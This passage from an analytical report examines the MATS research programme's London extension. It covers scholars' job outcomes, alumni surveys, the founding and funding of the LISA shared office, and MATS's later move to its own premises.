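In the exit survey, at least 60% of scholars already worried that they lacked the technical experience employers wanted, such as three to five years of software or machine learning engineering at the top labs. Four months of research could not provide that experience, even if it led to a good paper. Most also worried about competition for a small number of jobs, and a few wondered whether doing MATS again was their best realistic option.

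MATS attributed the unemployment partly to this shortage of jobs and partly to the scholars' preparation. Some had no backup plan, some found it hard to move from a supervised programme into industry, and some lacked the necessary skills or research experience. MATS also called the unemployment a partial failure of its own arrangements for departing scholars. Research managers had sometimes encouraged scholars to think about careers, but MATS had no systematic process for doing so.

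It proposed to identify scholars at risk earlier, such as those with visa problems or gaps in their technical skills, and to give them regular career coaching. Scholars would develop backup plans, prepare for job applications and get help finding collaborators. This would probably have helped the scholars who were counting on a job with one employer. But coaching can't create more jobs, and if several scholars apply for the same post, helping one may only change who gets it.

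### Later career evidence

There is much less evidence about later extension cohorts. MATS's *Program Manager* (2026), a job advert for someone to help run the extension, puts recent cohorts at 70 to 80 scholars, about twice the size of 5.1. According to the advert, scholars typically finish with at least one paper at a major machine learning conference and a next step secured, such as a safety job at a frontier lab, a place in academia or funding for independent research. MATS doesn't say how many took each route, so it is unclear whether scholars now reach frontier labs more often.

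The job in the same advert includes running professional-development sessions and tracking what happens to scholars afterwards. So MATS has acted on at least part of its 2024 diagnosis, but it has not published results showing whether the changes worked.

Figures for MATS as a whole are better. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people, 46% of those eligible, replied. Among them, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), and 29% did independent alignment research. The total of 78% is close to the 83% of respondents from MATS 5.1 who did at least some safety work. However, the alumni survey included both people who had done an extension and people who had not, and some had had two years to find work.

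In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of all its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. To estimate what the extension adds, MATS would need to compare scholars who continued with similar ones who left after the main programme, but it has not published such a comparison.

Some alumni have reached frontier labs. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to join Anthropic's team on model organisms, models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. LISA also says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired its residents, but it doesn't specify how many had been MATS scholars. MATS employs alumni too. According to its staff biographies, one of its London research managers worked with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo on monitoring AI systems during both MATS 8.0 and its extension, 8.1.

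### How LISA grew out of MATS

LISA's founders had described the shortage of jobs that 5.1 scholars later faced. Fox and colleagues argued that many strong researchers finished MATS or a relevant PhD and then struggled to find a safety job because organisations had few openings. Working independently was a poor alternative because they had nobody nearby to question their ideas or help when their software failed. A shared office would give them colleagues even if they had no employer.

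The people who set up that office knew the problem from MATS. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith co-founded both MATS and LISA, and sat on LISA's board without pay. Mike Brozowski had managed MATS's business operations in London before he became LISA's operations director, and Joe Murray, who ran the office day to day, had also worked on the London programme. James Fox, the research director, came from a PhD at Oxford. The advisory board, which helped decide which new members to admit, included Henry Sleight of MATS, Hobbhahn and the heads of other member organisations.

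LISA's founders gave other reasons for choosing London besides its visa rules and AI companies. They thought the city had many capable researchers and engineers who couldn't or didn't want to move to the San Francisco Bay Area because of partners, family or visas. The British government had held the first AI safety summit and set up an AI safety institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), and policymakers and researchers worked within half an hour of one another. London was also convenient for visitors from elsewhere in Britain and Europe. But they argued that hardly anyone had invested in shared facilities there.

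They also answered the objection that a government institute might make LISA redundant, writing that AISI concentrated on evaluating advanced models whereas LISA would house more fundamental research. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, because Apollo, one of LISA's main tenants, also evaluates advanced models and was a partner of the institute. A better answer is that a government institute mainly provides jobs for its own staff, and independent researchers still need somewhere to work.

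### Paying for the office

Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, another funder of AI safety work, paid for LISA's first six months. In its 2024 funding request, LISA set out three versions of what it could do over the next year:

- For $1.22 million, it would pay its staff and run a basic office with room for 120 researchers.
- For $2.28 million, it would also subsidise desks for individuals and new organisations.
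- For $3.74 million, it would add fellowships for ten researchers, at about $100,000 each.

The fellowships were meant for people who had already done strong safety research, including MATS graduates. They could have given some scholars from MATS 5.1 a year's income while they looked for a permanent job.

LISA probably never raised enough for the full plan. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) in March 2025 for general support. It also lists earlier grants of £640,000 over two years for a co-working space and £563,600, which Open Philanthropy dates to July 2024. The three grants total about $3.2 million, less than LISA had requested for one year of the largest version of its plan. LISA also charged long-term residents and approached other funders, so this was not its whole income. But when it advertised for a chief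 executive in early 2025, it had five full-time staff, called the co-working space its primary project and did not mention fellowships.

### Sharing an office

Extension scholars at LISA worked alongside Apollo, Leap Labs (a small AI research organisation), BlueDot Impact (which runs courses on AI safety) and ARENA's training course. BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Leaving Party*, an invitation to a farewell event, mentions LISA's moves from Moorgate to Whitechapel and then to Shoreditch.

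LISA's members met mostly over meals and at talks. During 5.1, MATS's London team started weekly short talks on Tuesdays, where scholars, MATS staff and other LISA members presented their work. LISA later took over the series. On Thursdays, Apollo, BlueDot or outside visitors gave longer talks. MATS also took the cohort to Google DeepMind's London office, where scholars pitched their projects to safety researchers they would have struggled to meet alone. However, MATS found no scholar who then joined a lab's safety team as planned.

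Some of these contacts led to a job or a new project. In LISA's collection of testimonials, Sleight reports that one 4.1 scholar took a job at a LISA member organisation and that several others started projects with members they hadn't worked with closely before. He doesn't name the scholar who was hired. It may have been Alexander Meinke, who had moved to Apollo by that December, but Apollo could have recruited him through other contacts.

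Tenants also report finding staff and collaborators through the office. Jessica Rumbelow, who heads Leap Labs, met its first full-time research hire, an ARENA graduate, there. BlueDot found extra teachers there at the last minute for workshops with the British government, and Hobbhahn credits LISA with several research collaborations at Apollo. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told LISA that two of his MATS scholars, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, had used the office while writing a paper he considered valuable. McDougall also ran ARENA, which was based in the same office.

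Another researcher told LISA about working in the British Library, hardly speaking to anyone and going in circles. After conversations in the office about a paper on superposition, the researcher emailed another researcher, who suggested talking to Lee Sharkey. Sharkey had already made progress on the same idea. An introduction like this can save months. The superposition paper came out in September 2022, a year before LISA opened, so the conversations may have taken place in an earlier London office.

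Members chose which successes to describe, and LISA collected their accounts while it was seeking funding. Sleight, Hobbhahn, Rumbelow and McDougall also sat on its advisory board. Their specific examples are believable, and the hire in particular would be hard to invent, but nobody has counted how often sharing the office produced no such benefit.

Many 5.1 scholars probably had little chance to benefit. If the 58% rate of regular attendance held for everyone at LISA, only about nine people, a quarter of the cohort, came in regularly. Even those who came in did not always find it easy to meet people. Scholars advised later cohorts to approach others in the office even if it felt awkward, and some wanted MATS to arrange more meetings with the organisations around them.

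### How much the extension did for London

MATS had a large part in creating LISA, supplying two founders and most of the first operations team. The extension brought scholars to the office from its first month, and a new office benefits from a group that is certain to return with each cohort. One alumnus told MATS that the programme had led them to join LISA, which then led to many other connections.

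The extension's effect on the wider research community is harder to establish. The boldest claim comes from a respondent to the 2024 alumni survey, who wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". MATS doesn't name the respondent, so it's unclear whether they were involved in founding Apollo and might know how its founders met. MATS also published the remark as an example of its own impact. Even if the claim is right, it credits MATS as a whole rather than the extension. Apollo's founders could have met in the Berkeley phase and settled in London for other reasons.

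London also had much to offer researchers apart from MATS. Google DeepMind had been there for more than a decade before the first MATS cohort. In a job advert for its director, AISI puts its technical staff at over 100, several times the number of 5.1 scholars at LISA. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, wrote in support of LISA, arguing that London needed a shared office because it already had many safety researchers, strong universities and the labs' offices.

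GovAI, which researches AI governance, has since added to the city's facilities. Its annual report for 2025 describes a new London office where it tried offering desks and hosting events. LASR Labs, which trains researchers by having them write a paper in small teams, also runs its programme from LISA. Neither organisation depends on MATS scholars.

On this evidence, the extension probably gave London a shared safety office sooner than it would otherwise have had one, and helped fill it in the first year. It is much less likely to have created the city's research community, since MATS came to London partly because of the researchers and companies already there. Giving the extension more credit would require evidence that scholars came to London because of it and then stayed, and MATS has published no figures on that.

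### Whether the extension is still at LISA

MATS now has its own London office, and the extension has probably moved there. *Community Manager (London)* (2026), a MATS job advert dated 14 April, places the office on Central Street. LISA is at 25 Holywell Row, according to a copy of its Charity Commission entry that lists a trustee appointed later that month.

A July advert, MATS's *Office Manager (London)* (2026), leaves little doubt that MATS's London office is separate from LISA's. It names Fora, a commercial office provider, as the supplier of MATS's workspace, and makes the manager responsible for key cards, meals and supplies. LISA had provided much of this for earlier cohorts. Another July advert, for the extension's programme manager, says that extension scholars work in "our London and Berkeley offices" or remotely. This is the closest MATS comes to saying that scholars in London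 now use its own office, though some could still have desks at LISA.

The date of the move is less certain. In an early 2025 advert for a chief executive, LISA named the MATS extension among the programmes it housed. That spring, LASR Labs also listed it as an occupant of LISA in its call for applications. In the equivalent call a year later, LASR Labs instead named Apollo, BlueDot, ARENA and the Pivotal research fellowship. Both lists gave only examples, so the extension's absence from the second is weak evidence by itself, but it fits a move between spring 2025 and April 2026.

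MATS's *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)*, an advert from autumn 2025, refers to "our office in Old Street, London". This would narrow the date if it meant the present office, but it could also mean LISA's, since LISA had given Old Street as its location earlier that year.

Growth is the most likely reason for the change. MATS had only two staff in London during 5.1, but now has at least eight research managers, an office manager and a community manager there, according to its staff biographies. The extension has doubled in size since 5.1, and London now also hosts scholars in the main programme. MATS is now large enough to run an office itself, which it was not in 2023.

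LISA has lost other long-standing tenants. BlueDot said in its farewell invitation, sent after three years at LISA, that most of its staff were moving to San Francisco to open an office there. MATS and LISA remain connected through Kidd, who runs MATS and was still a LISA trustee in 2026.
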